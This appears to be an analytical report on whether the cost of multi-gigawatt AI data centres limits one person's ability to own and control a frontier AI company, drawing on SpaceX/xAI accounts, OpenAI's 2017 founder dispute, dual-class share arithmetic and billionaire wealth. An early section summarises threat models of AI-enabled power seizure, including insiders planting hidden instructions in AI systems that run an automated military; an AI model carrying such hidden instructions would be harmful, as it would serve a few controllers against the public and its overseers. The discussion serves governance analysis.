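# Can one person own a frontier AI company? Capital requirements as a limit on sole ownership and control

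## Owning, controlling and paying for a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company trains AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. The few companies that do this include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The largest data centres they use draw gigawatts of electricity and cost tens of billions of dollars each. If advanced AI gives great power to whoever directs it, does this cost prevent one person from directing it alone?

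xAI is the clearest test. Elon Musk, one of the richest people in the world, founded the company in 2023. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired it in February 2026 and listed on the stock market that June. Musk has taken other people's money on a very large scale and has stayed in charge. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds the deciding votes, is a useful comparison because it already had a large and profitable business when the AI spending began.

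### The worry about a single controller

Several authors treat control by one person as a real possibility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that almost all global power could end up with a single country, a single company, or "even just one person". It describes some violent routes, such as insiders planting hidden instructions in the AI systems that run an automated military. It also describes commercial ones, in which a company could make a temporary lead permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its own favour. It refers readers to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) on the seizure of power, who examined how a small group could use AI to take over a state.

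*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies run internally, describes how a company could gain political power without anyone planning a coup. If a government came to depend on the company's systems for critical work, political power would gradually shift to the company or the individuals who control it. The primer also warns that a small group with highly advanced AI might be able to stage a deliberate coup without the many human conspirators one traditionally requires.

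The arguments above concern what a controller could do with AI systems more capable than those that existed when the arguments were made. They don't explain how someone would gain that control, and the cost of AI has opposing effects on whether anyone could. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists cost among the causes of concentration because only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models, which results in an oligopoly of five. The number of people who make decisions inside each company is a separate matter. If each of the five companies had a single controller, five people would control the field.

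### The restraint argument

The same expense might also protect against one-person rule. If training the most capable systems costs more than any one person can spend, anyone who wants to build them must take money from others. People who provide sums that large normally get rights in exchange, such as votes, board seats or the power to demand repayment. If they can use those rights to stop the head of the company or change his course, he does not direct it alone. This restraint argument fails if one person can pay the whole bill, if investors will pay without getting rights, or if they get rights that they cannot or will not use.

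Much of the material for the argument that capital requirements limit sole ownership is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which he wrote to make a different case. He proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, should come from companies whose shares investors all over the world can buy. One advantage he claims is that such companies may discourage extreme concentrations of power, which he thinks could arise more easily under nationalisation or in a closely held private company. In an appendix, he explains that as companies' needs climb into the hundreds of billions of dollars, fewer private investors have enough money, which pushes companies to list on a stock market, where they can reach a larger pool of investors. A listing also brings disclosure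 duties, whistleblower rules, activist investors, lawsuits and possible dilution of the founder's control.

Bostrom counts these as drawbacks because he is considering the company's interests. As a remedy, he suggests several classes of share, so that founders keep a large degree of control while new investors come in. In the same appendix, he therefore explains both why a founder might need the public's money and how he could take it without giving up much control. He also observed, in mid-2025, that the limited supply of private money had not yet proved decisive. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, complained that the plan seems to legitimise extra influence for founders and early investors.

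### Owning and controlling

Whether outside money restrains a founder depends on what he gives up to get it. A sole owner holds all, or nearly all, of a company's shares. A sole controller can decide what the company does without anyone else's consent, however much of it he owns. A person can be one without being the other. A founder who owns every share but has promised his bank not to sell the main data centre without its agreement is a sole owner but not a sole controller, because he needs consent for a large decision. A founder who has sold nine-tenths of the shares may still be the sole controller if the tenth he kept carries most of the votes.

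A share carries two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the investor to a portion of the profits, and of the sale price if someone buys the company. Control rights let the investor vote, appoint directors, and approve or block decisions. In the simplest company, every share carries one vote and an equal slice of the profits, so each investor's voting power is proportional to their share of the profits. Dual-class shares break that proportion by giving one class more votes per share than another.

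A hypothetical company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each and 20 special shares with ten votes each. Every share has the same claim on profits. Outside investors hold all the ordinary shares, and the founder holds all the special ones.

| Holder | Shares | Portion of the profits | Votes | Portion of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investors | 100 | 83.3% | 100 | 33.3% |
| Founder | 20 | 16.7% | 200 | 66.7% |

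If the company pays out $120 million, the investors receive $100 million and the founder $20 million, but the founder outvotes the investors two to one when shareholders elect the board of directors. Votes matter mainly in these elections, because the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest transactions. If the founder is also the chief executive, he reports to directors he chose.

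He can keep selling shares and still have a majority with his 200 votes until outsiders hold 200 ordinary shares. When they hold 199, he has 50.1% of the votes and 9.1% of the profits. More generally, suppose the founder holds a fraction c of all the shares, with k votes on each of his shares and one on each of the others. His votes are proportional to kc and the others' to 1 − c, so he has a majority as long as c is greater than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share he needs a little over 9% of the equity, with a hundred votes about 1%, and with a thousand about 0.1%. If the new shares carry no votes, there is no minimum stake.

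The number of votes attached to a founder's share varies widely. SpaceX's founder shares carry ten votes each, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up whose founding team includes many former OpenAI researchers, the founders' shares were to carry 100 times the votes of standard shares, according to a report in The Information cited in Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025). The company declined to comment. One critic quoted by Fortune objected that when a founder can win every board vote, the other directors have no real say in decisions such as when to sell the company. Bostrom gives a hypothetical example of a share with a thousand votes. He suggests that key parties might receive such shares as founder shares, but adds that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread.

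The rule also gives a rough idea of how much money a founder can raise before he loses his majority. At a constant share price, a founder with ten-vote shares can let the company sell one-vote shares worth almost ten times his own stake, or nearly $500 billion if his stake is worth $50 billion. Dilution alone is therefore a weak restraint on a founder whose company the market already values highly. The calculation assumes that investors keep paying full price for shares with little voting power, but they may instead insist on a discount or on special contractual rights. Even if the founder keeps a majority of votes, company law and the company's charter can reserve some decisions for other holders.

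### Four ways to pay, and what each provider gets

A company can pay for chips and buildings in several ways, including selling new equity and borrowing. If it sells equity, it never has to repay the money, but the buyer gets cash-flow rights and usually votes. A large investor may also negotiate a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. If the company borrows, it must repay the debt with interest, but the lender normally gets no vote and no share of the profits. The lender instead gets covenants, which are promises in the loan contract that give the lender specified rights if the company breaks them, and often a claim on particular assets if the company fails to pay.

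In a lease, another firm buys the chips or the building and rents them to the AI company. That firm can normally take the asset back if the company stops paying rent. Lastly, the company can spend retained earnings, which are profits it has kept instead of paying them out as dividends. This gives nobody new any rights, though the existing shareholders go without the dividend.

A founder who wants to keep control would presumably use retained earnings first, but a young AI company may have none. Debt and leases don't reduce his voting power. Lenders and lessors have little influence over what the company builds while it makes its payments and keeps its other commitments, but they gain a strong position if it gets into trouble. The effect of equity on his control depends on the share class and the contract. A founder's need for $20 billion of other people's money is therefore little evidence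 of whether anyone can stop him.

### When the money and the control came up together

OpenAI's founders argued over ownership and control in 2017, when frontier AI required far less money. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit in 2015, with Elon Musk as co-chair and a funder. In July 2017, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially each year, although he thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. The founders agreed with Musk that they needed a for-profit company to raise such money. According to OpenAI (2024), which published the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Musk then demanded a majority of the equity, control of the company and the post of chief executive. One message from the talks put his stake at 50 to 60%.

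Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected that September, telling Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They admitted that they had not pressed him on control earlier because they were thinking about the financial return and considered their own equity good enough. This bears on the restraint argument because investors with a large stake in a rising company may well reason the same way.

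OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was in litigation with Musk, so its summary of his demands calls for some caution. The objection is well documented, since ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same email from the court case. Musk's proposal, which OpenAI reproduces, is milder than the summary. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew, and that on a board of sixteen he would have a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman did not believe that he would give up control once the company was close to AGI.

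OpenAI's need for capital nearly gave it a single controller. By its own account, it came close to accepting Musk's terms, and he was attractive as a partner partly because he could fund the company. He also tried to use his funding as leverage, as funders usually do. OpenAI states in another account of the dispute that he withheld money in the middle of the talks, and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations in his place. The pressure failed because another funder was available. But Hoffman only had to cover running costs, and a funder who withdrew from a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars would be much harder to replace.

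Small investors have even less effect by declining to invest. The commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* had turned down a place in Anthropic's first funding round, at a valuation of $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of catastrophe. By the time of the comment, Anthropic was planning a round at a valuation of $170 billion.

It is unclear how much power investors have over AI companies in general. *Determining the power of investors over frontier AI labs*, a research proposal from 2024, notes the common belief that investors force these companies to put profit ahead of safety, and asks whether investors can force them to do anything. Its author expects the answer to vary with the company, the type of decision and the timescale, and thinks the companies may have largely freed themselves from their investors. A reader replied that informal power may matter more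 than formal power, citing the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Only the board had the legal power to remove him. Microsoft, the company's largest backer, had no formal control over OpenAI, but it could credibly threaten to hire away the staff, and OpenAI had reason to want its future investment. This leverage helped Altman return within days.

Funders may also use their influence in ways that make nobody safer. TIME treated Anthropic's need to raise more money as a danger, because pressure from large corporate investors could make it harder for the company to keep its AI from becoming dangerous. An investor who can force a founder to release a product sooner does limit the founder's control, which supports the restraint argument as stated. But this gives little reason to hope that outside money will make the founder careful.

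To test the argument step by step, this section starts with the price of a leading cluster and the amount that the owner of a very large fortune could really spend on one. It then covers who supplies the rest of the money and on what terms. It ends with whether those suppliers, including shareholders, lenders, chip makers and state funds, have any power over the owner that they have a reason to use and could use without too much harm to themselves.

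## What a multi-gigawatt training cluster costs

Companies describe the size of an AI data centre by the electric power it can draw, since power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Building one gigawatt of AI data centre costs between $35 billion and $55 billion, according to most recent estimates. More than half of that usually goes on computing equipment that the owner must replace within several years.

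### One gigawatt, part by part

The most expensive components are the accelerators, the chips that do the enormous number of simple calculations needed to train an AI model. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Networking equipment links thousands of accelerators so they can train one model together. The rest of the money goes to land, a building, cooling, and the electrical equipment that brings power to the chips.

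*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware makes up $30 billion, and the other $14 billion covers land, construction labour, the building, and the mechanical and electrical equipment.

Bernstein, which sells research to investors, estimated a cost of about $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It started with the cost of one rack, a cabinet that holds 72 Nvidia GPUs, which it put at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. In the same proportions, $35 billion would cover about $20 billion of hardware and $15 billion of infrastructure. GPUs account for about 39% of the total, or nearly $14 billion, according to Techflie's *Why Nvidia is worth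 $5 trillion* (2025), an anonymous blog post that relays Bernstein's figures. If Bernstein and Epoch AI separate hardware and site costs in the same way, their site estimates are nearly equal and their hardware estimates differ by $10 billion.

Part of that gap probably comes from the price of a rack. In ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, an American data centre spends just over $5.6 billion on nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks, or about $2.6 million each, a quarter less than Bernstein's figure for compute hardware. Another part may come from which power is counted. Epoch AI counts only the power that the servers draw, but a site also needs power for cooling and loses some before it reaches the servers. If the whole site draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, the ratio Epoch AI uses elsewhere, $44 billion per gigawatt of server power becomes about $39 billion per gigawatt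 of total power.

Chip makers give figures that suit their own business. Nvidia told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, and it benefits if investors expect large sales from each new data centre. Bernstein thought Nvidia was basing its figure on later, more expensive generations of chips. Broadcom and AMD, which sell competing chips, have given figures of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, but these cover only what suppliers like them could hope to sell and leave out most of the cost of the site.

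Financial firms also have an interest, because they earn money when clients invest. *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026), a note from the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, gives a range of $30 billion to $50 billion. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives its estimate for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that SpaceX plans to buy. Digital Citizen is a consumer technology site, so its number deserves less weight than Epoch AI's, though the two are close.

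Older estimates are lower. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* estimated $30 billion per gigawatt, including about $20 billion for chips. It calculated the rest by multiplying the cost of a 100-megawatt building, about $1 billion, by ten. This assumes that a site ten times larger costs ten times as much, and it leaves out any power plants a company may have to build where the grid can't supply enough.

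### Checking the estimates against SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX publishes both its AI spending and its computing capacity, so readers can calculate its spending per gigawatt. It reports capacity as "nameplate compute", which is the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the power each one draws with its supporting equipment, according to the financial newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). This measure excludes cooling and power losses, so it is similar to Epoch AI's server power.

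SpaceX (2026) reported AI capital expenditure of $15.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while capacity rose from 1.0 to 1.4 gigawatts, which works out to about $40 billion per added gigawatt. In the third quarter, the company spent $16.4 billion on AI, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026, Reuters). Capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts, according to *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* (Gulf News), so the cost per added gigawatt rose to about $55 billion.

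The price of building a data centre is unlikely to have risen by more than a third in three months. SpaceX rounds its capacity to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the 0.3 gigawatts it added in the third quarter could be between 0.2 and 0.4. With that rounding alone, the cost could be anywhere from $41 billion to $82 billion per gigawatt.

Timing also makes the cost of capacity hard to estimate, because SpaceX may pay for equipment in one quarter, receive it in another and switch it on in a third. Across the whole company, unpaid bills to suppliers fell by $3.5 billion in the first half of 2026, so some of the cash spent then probably paid for goods that had arrived earlier. Those bills rose by $5.0 billion in the third quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX was also spending on unfinished sites, which makes the capacity it switched on look more expensive than it was.

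Measuring over a longer period reduces these errors. According to its registration statement, SpaceX's AI capital expenditure was $12.7 billion in 2025, including $3.3 billion in the first half. It therefore spent about $49.4 billion from July 2025 to September 2026, while capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.7 gigawatts.

| Period | AI capital expenditure | Capacity added | Cost per added gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
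| April to June 2026 | $15.8 billion | 0.4 GW | $40 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.4 billion | 0.3 GW | $55 billion |
| July 2025 to September 2026 | $49.4 billion | 1.3 GW | $38 billion |

Even the fifteen-month figure leaves out some chips, because SpaceX leases part of its equipment and leased equipment doesn't appear in capital expenditure. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX obtained $3.9 billion of equipment through leases and similar financing in the first half of 2026. Adding it brings the fifteen-month cost to $41 billion per gigawatt, and leases from the other quarters would raise it further. SpaceX's accounts are therefore compatible with Epoch AI's $44 billion but fit less well with the top of Nvidia's range, at least for the chips SpaceX was installing at the time.

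An earlier draft of the SpaceX prospectus gave a far lower figure. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX built the first two clusters at Colossus II, its newer large data centre, for $2.7 million per megawatt, or $2.7 billion per gigawatt. The article concludes that SpaceX could earn back its investment in less than a month. But the figure almost certainly excludes the chips, which cost $20 billion or more per gigawatt in both Bernstein's and Epoch AI's estimates. The article also calls the figure a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about $11 billion per gigawatt, a normal price for a site without its computers. SpaceX may well put up buildings and power supplies cheaply, but chips would still make up most of the total cost.

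### One, two and ten gigawatts

The table below shows the cost of data centres of three sizes at three prices per gigawatt of server power. The lowest price is Bernstein's estimate, the middle one is Epoch AI's, and the highest is the result for SpaceX's third quarter, which is also in the middle of Nvidia's range. All three prices include the chips and the rest of the site. The last two columns give yearly costs after construction.

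| Capacity | At $35 billion per GW | At $44 billion per GW | At $55 billion per GW | Electricity per year | Replacing computing hardware, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $35 billion | $44 billion | $55 billion | $0.6 billion | $5 billion to $7.5 billion |
| 2 GW | $70 billion | $88 billion | $110 billion | $1.2 billion | $10 billion to $15 billion |
| 10 GW | $350 billion | $440 billion | $550 billion | $6 billion | $50 billion to $75 billion |

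In August 2026 Musk said that SpaceX would have up to 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 (Axios, *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, 2026). The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* estimates how many chips that would take. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts in September, so it would have to add 8.3 to reach 10, which would cost about $365 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. That is more than twice the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the second quarter of 2026, which was $170 billion according to figures collected by Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology companies.

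Musk raised the target in October, when he said he would be surprised by anything below 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors calculates that this would take at least $225 billion of spending on computing in 2027 alone. That figure assumes a very low price of $22.5 billion per gigawatt, which is the least SpaceX expected to spend on AI in the fourth quarter divided by the most capacity it expected to add. At the newsletter's upper price of $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the total is about $362 billion.

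SpaceX may not build so much so soon. The investment firm ARK had forecast less than 8 gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. Musk has also mentioned 20 gigawatts, but Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) explains that this "tentative target" refers to power and cooling, which the company could have ready before it has chips to install. Not all of the capacity would be used to train xAI's models, since SpaceX rents much of it to other AI companies. Ten gigawatts would be the capacity of all of SpaceX's data centers together, and xAI could train a model on a fraction of it.

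Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* models a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, running at 71% of capacity on average, with electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Including 14% extra for cooling and losses, the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $590 million. Even at double the price, electricity would cost far less than replacing the chips. The difficulty is getting enough power quickly, and an owner who builds his own generators will probably pay more for the site.

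Computing hardware worth $30 billion costs $7.5 billion a year to replace if it lasts four years and $5 billion a year if it lasts six. These figures exclude interest and assume that the replacement costs as much as the original. SpaceX's accounts also provide a check here. In the second quarter of 2026, its AI business recorded $1.9 billion in depreciation and amortization, the accounting charges for the loss in value of equipment and of assets such as software. At that rate, the annual charge would be $7.5 billion, or a little over $6 billion per gigawatt of average capacity that quarter. Some of it relates to assets other than chips.

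Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs a total of $8.5 billion a year, including the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Epoch AI counts the pay of the people who run the building but not of the researchers who design the models. SpaceX doesn't publish researchers' pay separately. Its AI business recorded $2.2 billion of research and development expenses in the second quarter of 2026, including both computing and salaries. Employees of the AI business also received about $0.5 billion in share-based pay that quarter, or $2 billion a year at that rate. SpaceX still spent about seven times as much on AI capital projects as on AI research and development.

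### One run, one cluster and a place at the frontier

Competing in AI takes much more capital than the often-quoted price of training a single model. A training run occupies a cluster for weeks or months, and the company then uses the same chips for other work. The cost of a run is therefore roughly the cluster's yearly cost, multiplied by the fraction of the year the run takes and the fraction of the cluster it uses. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt cluster at $8.5 billion, so a run that uses the whole cluster for three months costs about $2.1 billion. The company must still find about $44 billion to build the cluster.

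A run of that kind also depends on many smaller experiments, some of which fail. The cost of the model includes these experiments, so figures for the final run alone are too low. Runs may also become much larger. Anthropic's chief executive has said that building a model may one day cost $100 billion, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* At Epoch AI's price, that would pay for almost 12 gigawatts for a year.

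An owner who can afford a cluster will still soon fall behind if he buys only one. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continues, today's record holder will have about 30% of the record capacity in a year and less than a tenth in two years. The cost of holding the record has also risen fast, though it should rise more slowly than capacity because newer chips provide more computing capacity per dollar.

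SpaceX's AI capital expenditure grew from $12.7 billion in all of 2025 to about $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Sriram reported that the company expected its total capital spending to stay near the third-quarter level of $19.6 billion. Hargreaves Lansdown and Cape Fear Advisors both forecast $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter, which fits better with the planned growth in capacity. On their forecast, if AI keeps its share of capital spending, the company will have spent around $70 billion on AI in 2026, more than five times the 2025 figure.

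This yearly bill is a bigger obstacle to sole ownership than the price of one cluster. A person could sell assets once to pay for a one-gigawatt cluster, but to stay among the leaders he would have to find a larger sum the next year, while the chips he had already bought were losing value.

### Could efficiency or renting make ownership unnecessary?

These costs would matter much less if a company could reach the frontier with fewer chips. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computing, and chips keep improving, so the cost of a fixed level of capability falls. If it halved every year, a model that needs a $44 billion cluster today would need a $5.5 billion cluster in three years, which many more people could afford.

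But the leading companies benefit from the same improvements, and so far they have used them to build more capable systems rather than to save money. Epoch AI reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Someone who spends $5.5 billion in three years' time would match today's models, but competitors would have better ones by then.

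Whether this answers the objection depends on how AI would give its owner power over others. If the power comes from having better AI than everyone else, the cost that matters is that of building a frontier system, which is rising. If it comes from having AI that reaches some fixed level, such as being able to do the work of a large staff of engineers or soldiers, the cost of reaching that level will fall until one person can afford it, so high costs only delay the problem. By then, others would have systems at least as capable, which might limit what the owner could do with his.

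A secret training method would be a more serious exception. A company that needed only a tenth of the computing could match a 10-gigawatt rival with one gigawatt. At Epoch AI's price, its owner would need $44 billion instead of $440 billion. That is still a lot of money, and the owner would have to keep the method secret long enough to build and use the cluster.

Renting is already common among frontier companies. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus 1, SpaceX's older large data centre, under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). Renting means Anthropic does not have to raise the price of the data centre up front, but three years of rent come to $45 billion, about what it costs to build a gigawatt of data centre capacity.

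New customers seem to pay even higher prices. Asianet Newsable quotes an analyst at ARK who put recent SpaceX contracts above $50 billion per gigawatt, while SpaceX's chief financial officer said that new equipment pays for itself in less than a year. Together, these statements suggest that $50 billion is one year's rent. Musk said that even H100s, Nvidia chips several generations old, rent for more than they did when new, and that SpaceX had looked for spare capacity elsewhere and found none. He sells computing power, so he has a reason to describe it as scarce. The long contract with Anthropic is better evidence that customers will pay such large sums.

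Renting is cheaper for a single attempt. At $50 billion a year, renting a gigawatt for three months would cost $12.5 billion, against $44 billion to build it, if someone had a gigawatt free and agreed to rent it out so briefly. SpaceX prefers short contracts because it can raise the price at each renewal. Over four years at the same rent, a tenant would pay $200 billion without gaining ownership of the cluster, more than four times what it would cost to build.

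## How much of the largest fortunes could be spent on one

Six technology billionaires could each, on paper, buy at least three gigawatts of AI data centre at about $44 billion per gigawatt. They are Musk, Zuckerberg, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, the Google co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison. The table gives two estimates of each man's net worth. Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026) lists the Forbes estimates. The Bloomberg estimates come from TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026) for 3 December and from International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026) for 12 November.

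| Person | Forbes, 1 December 2026 | Bloomberg | Mostly made of | Gigawatts at $44 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | $890 billion | $902 billion (3 December) | About 38% of SpaceX, including options, and nearly 11% of Tesla | 20.2 |
| Bezos | $377 billion | $372 billion (3 December) | About 8% of Amazon | 8.6 |
| Page | $244 billion | $252 billion (3 December) | Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent | 5.5 |
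| Brin | $225 billion | $235 billion (3 December) | Shares in Alphabet | 5.1 |
| Zuckerberg | $218 billion | $222 billion (12 November) | About 13% of Meta | 5.0 |
| Ellison | $150 billion | $171 billion (12 November) | Shares in Oracle | 3.4 |

The last column divides the Forbes estimate by $44 billion, which makes sole ownership look easier than it is. Chip makers and builders want cash, but Forbes and Bloomberg value a person's shares at the latest price, as if the owner could sell all of them at that price.

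The estimates change quickly. Forbes put Musk's fortune at $816.9 billion on 25 November, according to International Business Times, so it rose by $73 billion, more than the price of a one-gigawatt cluster, in six days. Estimators also disagreed widely before SpaceX had a public share price. In December 2025, Bloomberg put Musk's fortune at $627 billion and Barron's put it at nearly $750 billion, according to Mint's *AI shuffles the ranks of billionaires. Musk remains on top*.

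### From shares to cash

Most of Musk's wealth is in SpaceX. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) lists 849 million one-vote shares and 3.917 billion ten-vote shares that he holds without further conditions, mostly through trusts. He also has options to buy another 350 million ten-vote shares at about $8.40 each. SpaceX shares closed at $139.87 on 2 December, according to AktienCheck's *SpaceX Aktie* (2026). At that price, his shares and options are worth about $713 billion, or four-fifths of his fortune.

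Musk can't sell any of those shares yet. When a company lists, its existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. SpaceX let some insiders start selling in August, but Musk has to wait 366 days from the June listing, according to International Business Times' *SpaceX Faces Another Insider Share Unlock*. Until June 2027 he could raise money only by borrowing or by selling his other assets, which are worth about $177 billion and are mostly Tesla stock.

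Once the lock-up ends, Musk will have to find buyers for his shares. SpaceX's listing raised $85.7 billion, nearly three times the previous record but less than the price of two gigawatts. In mid-October investors traded an average of about 91 million SpaceX shares a day, according to Google Finance, worth $12.7 billion at the December price. If Musk kept his sales to a tenth of that volume, he would need about nine weeks to sell $58 billion of stock and two years to sell nearly all of his shares.

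Other investors would see a founder selling and might sell too, or might sell before he started. Something like this may have happened in August, when the first SpaceX lock-up ended and insiders became free to sell more than 900 million shares. The price fell almost 14% the day before the lock-up ended and rose 6% the day it ended, according to Scripps News' *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today*. SpaceX had also just published its quarterly results, so the lock-up explains only part of the fall.

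A founder who sells shares must also pay tax. The US federal government charges 23.8% on large long-term gains from shares, and nearly the whole value of a founder's stock is gain because he paid almost nothing for it. Texas, where Musk lives, has no state income tax. To have $44 billion left after federal tax, a founder must sell shares for about $58 billion. If his selling lowers the average price by 20%, he must sell shares that were worth about $72 billion before the sale.

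Rich people often borrow against their shares instead of selling them, because a loan triggers no tax. In a margin loan, the borrower pledges shares to a bank, which can sell them if he doesn't repay. Banks lend only a fraction of the shares' value, since the price may fall. If it falls far enough, the bank makes a margin call, and the borrower must quickly repay part of the loan or pledge more shares. If a bank lends 20% of the shares' value and makes a margin call when the loan exceeds 35% of their current value, the call comes after the price has fallen by 43%. SpaceX's share price fell by about half between mid-June and early August.

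Musk could also lose votes by borrowing against his SpaceX shares. Under the company's charter, a ten-vote share becomes a one-vote share when its holder sells or pledges it, with some exceptions. He could pledge his 849 million one-vote shares without losing votes, if his lock-up permits it. They are worth $119 billion, so a loan of 20% of their value would give him $24 billion, enough for just over half a gigawatt. When SpaceX published the prospectus, he had pledged only 237,530 of its shares, now worth about $33 million.

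### The purchase of Twitter

Musk had to raise a large amount of cash from his shares in 2022, when he agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt of data center capacity. His regulatory filings show that in April he planned to take out a $12.5 billion margin loan against Tesla shares worth about five times as much. Tesla's share price then fell by about a third in a month, a drop that would have brought the loan close to a margin call. The filings show that he halved the planned loan in early May and abandoned it by the end of the month.

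A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley lent $13 billion to Twitter itself, so the company, not Musk, owed the interest. Other investors put about $7 billion toward the purchase, including $1 billion from Ellison, and a few large Twitter shareholders kept their shares instead of taking cash. Musk covered a little over half of the cost, counting the Twitter shares he already owned. He sold about $23 billion of Tesla stock in several batches from April to December, the last after the purchase closed.

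Tesla's shareholders bore some of the cost of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Tesla's shares fell 12% the day after he and Twitter announced the agreement, partly because investors expected him to sell some of his. This cut Tesla's market value by about $126 billion, nearly three times the price of Twitter. The shares fell around 65% over 2022, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell about a third. Higher interest rates and worries about demand for Tesla's cars also hurt the price, so nobody can say how much of the fall Musk's sales caused.

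He sold stock worth roughly a tenth of his fortune, which was then a little over $200 billion. A tenth of his fortune today would be $89 billion, or $68 billion after tax, which would buy about one and a half gigawatts. This is a rough guide, because he might have been willing to sell more if he had found no partners, and selling more might have pushed Tesla's price down further. But he relied on lenders and partners for nearly half the cost of a single purchase the size of one cluster. The banks also had an established business to lend against, whereas an AI cluster's chips lose their value quickly.

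### A fortune that shrinks when it is needed

All six men in the table hold most of their wealth in companies that spend heavily on AI. If investors come to doubt that the spending will pay off, those companies' share prices fall, and a founder who planned to sell shares to pay for a cluster must sell more of them to raise the same amount. The same doubts make outside investors less willing to put in money, so he would need his own fortune most when it had lost much of its value.

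SpaceX shares fell about 50% soon after the company's listing, from a record on 16 June to a close of $108.27 on 5 August. To pay for one gigawatt after tax, Musk would have had to sell about 270 million shares at the record price, or about 530 million at the August price. His SpaceX shares and options lost roughly $550 billion on paper in those seven weeks, enough for twelve gigawatts. His total fortune, which had passed $1 trillion in June, fell to $783 billion, according to Condon (2026), in *SpaceX races toward Musk’s $1 trillion dream*.

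Spending on AI seems to have caused some of the fall. In early August SpaceX reported second-quarter capital expenditure of $18.4 billion, most of it on AI and well above investors' expectations, and its shares fell by as much as 11%, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Condon reports that investors also feared Musk had oversold the prospects for space travel and for Grok, xAI's chatbot.

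In October, however, SpaceX reported even higher capital expenditure, and its shares rose by 8% in after-hours trading, as Hargreaves Lansdown noted. Revenue and profit beat forecasts, and the spending was lower than analysts expected, according to Pulso's *SpaceX perdió 1.084 mdd al tercer trimestre de 2026* (2026). Investors apparently accept very high spending as long as they see customers paying for the computing. Musk's fortune passed $1 trillion again that month.

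SpaceX's share price has since fallen and partly recovered. It stood at $127.44 on 27 November, 12% lower than 30 days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). It closed at $139.87 on 2 December, 29% above the August low but 38% below its highest price since the listing. Each $10 change in the share price changes Musk's wealth by about $51 billion.

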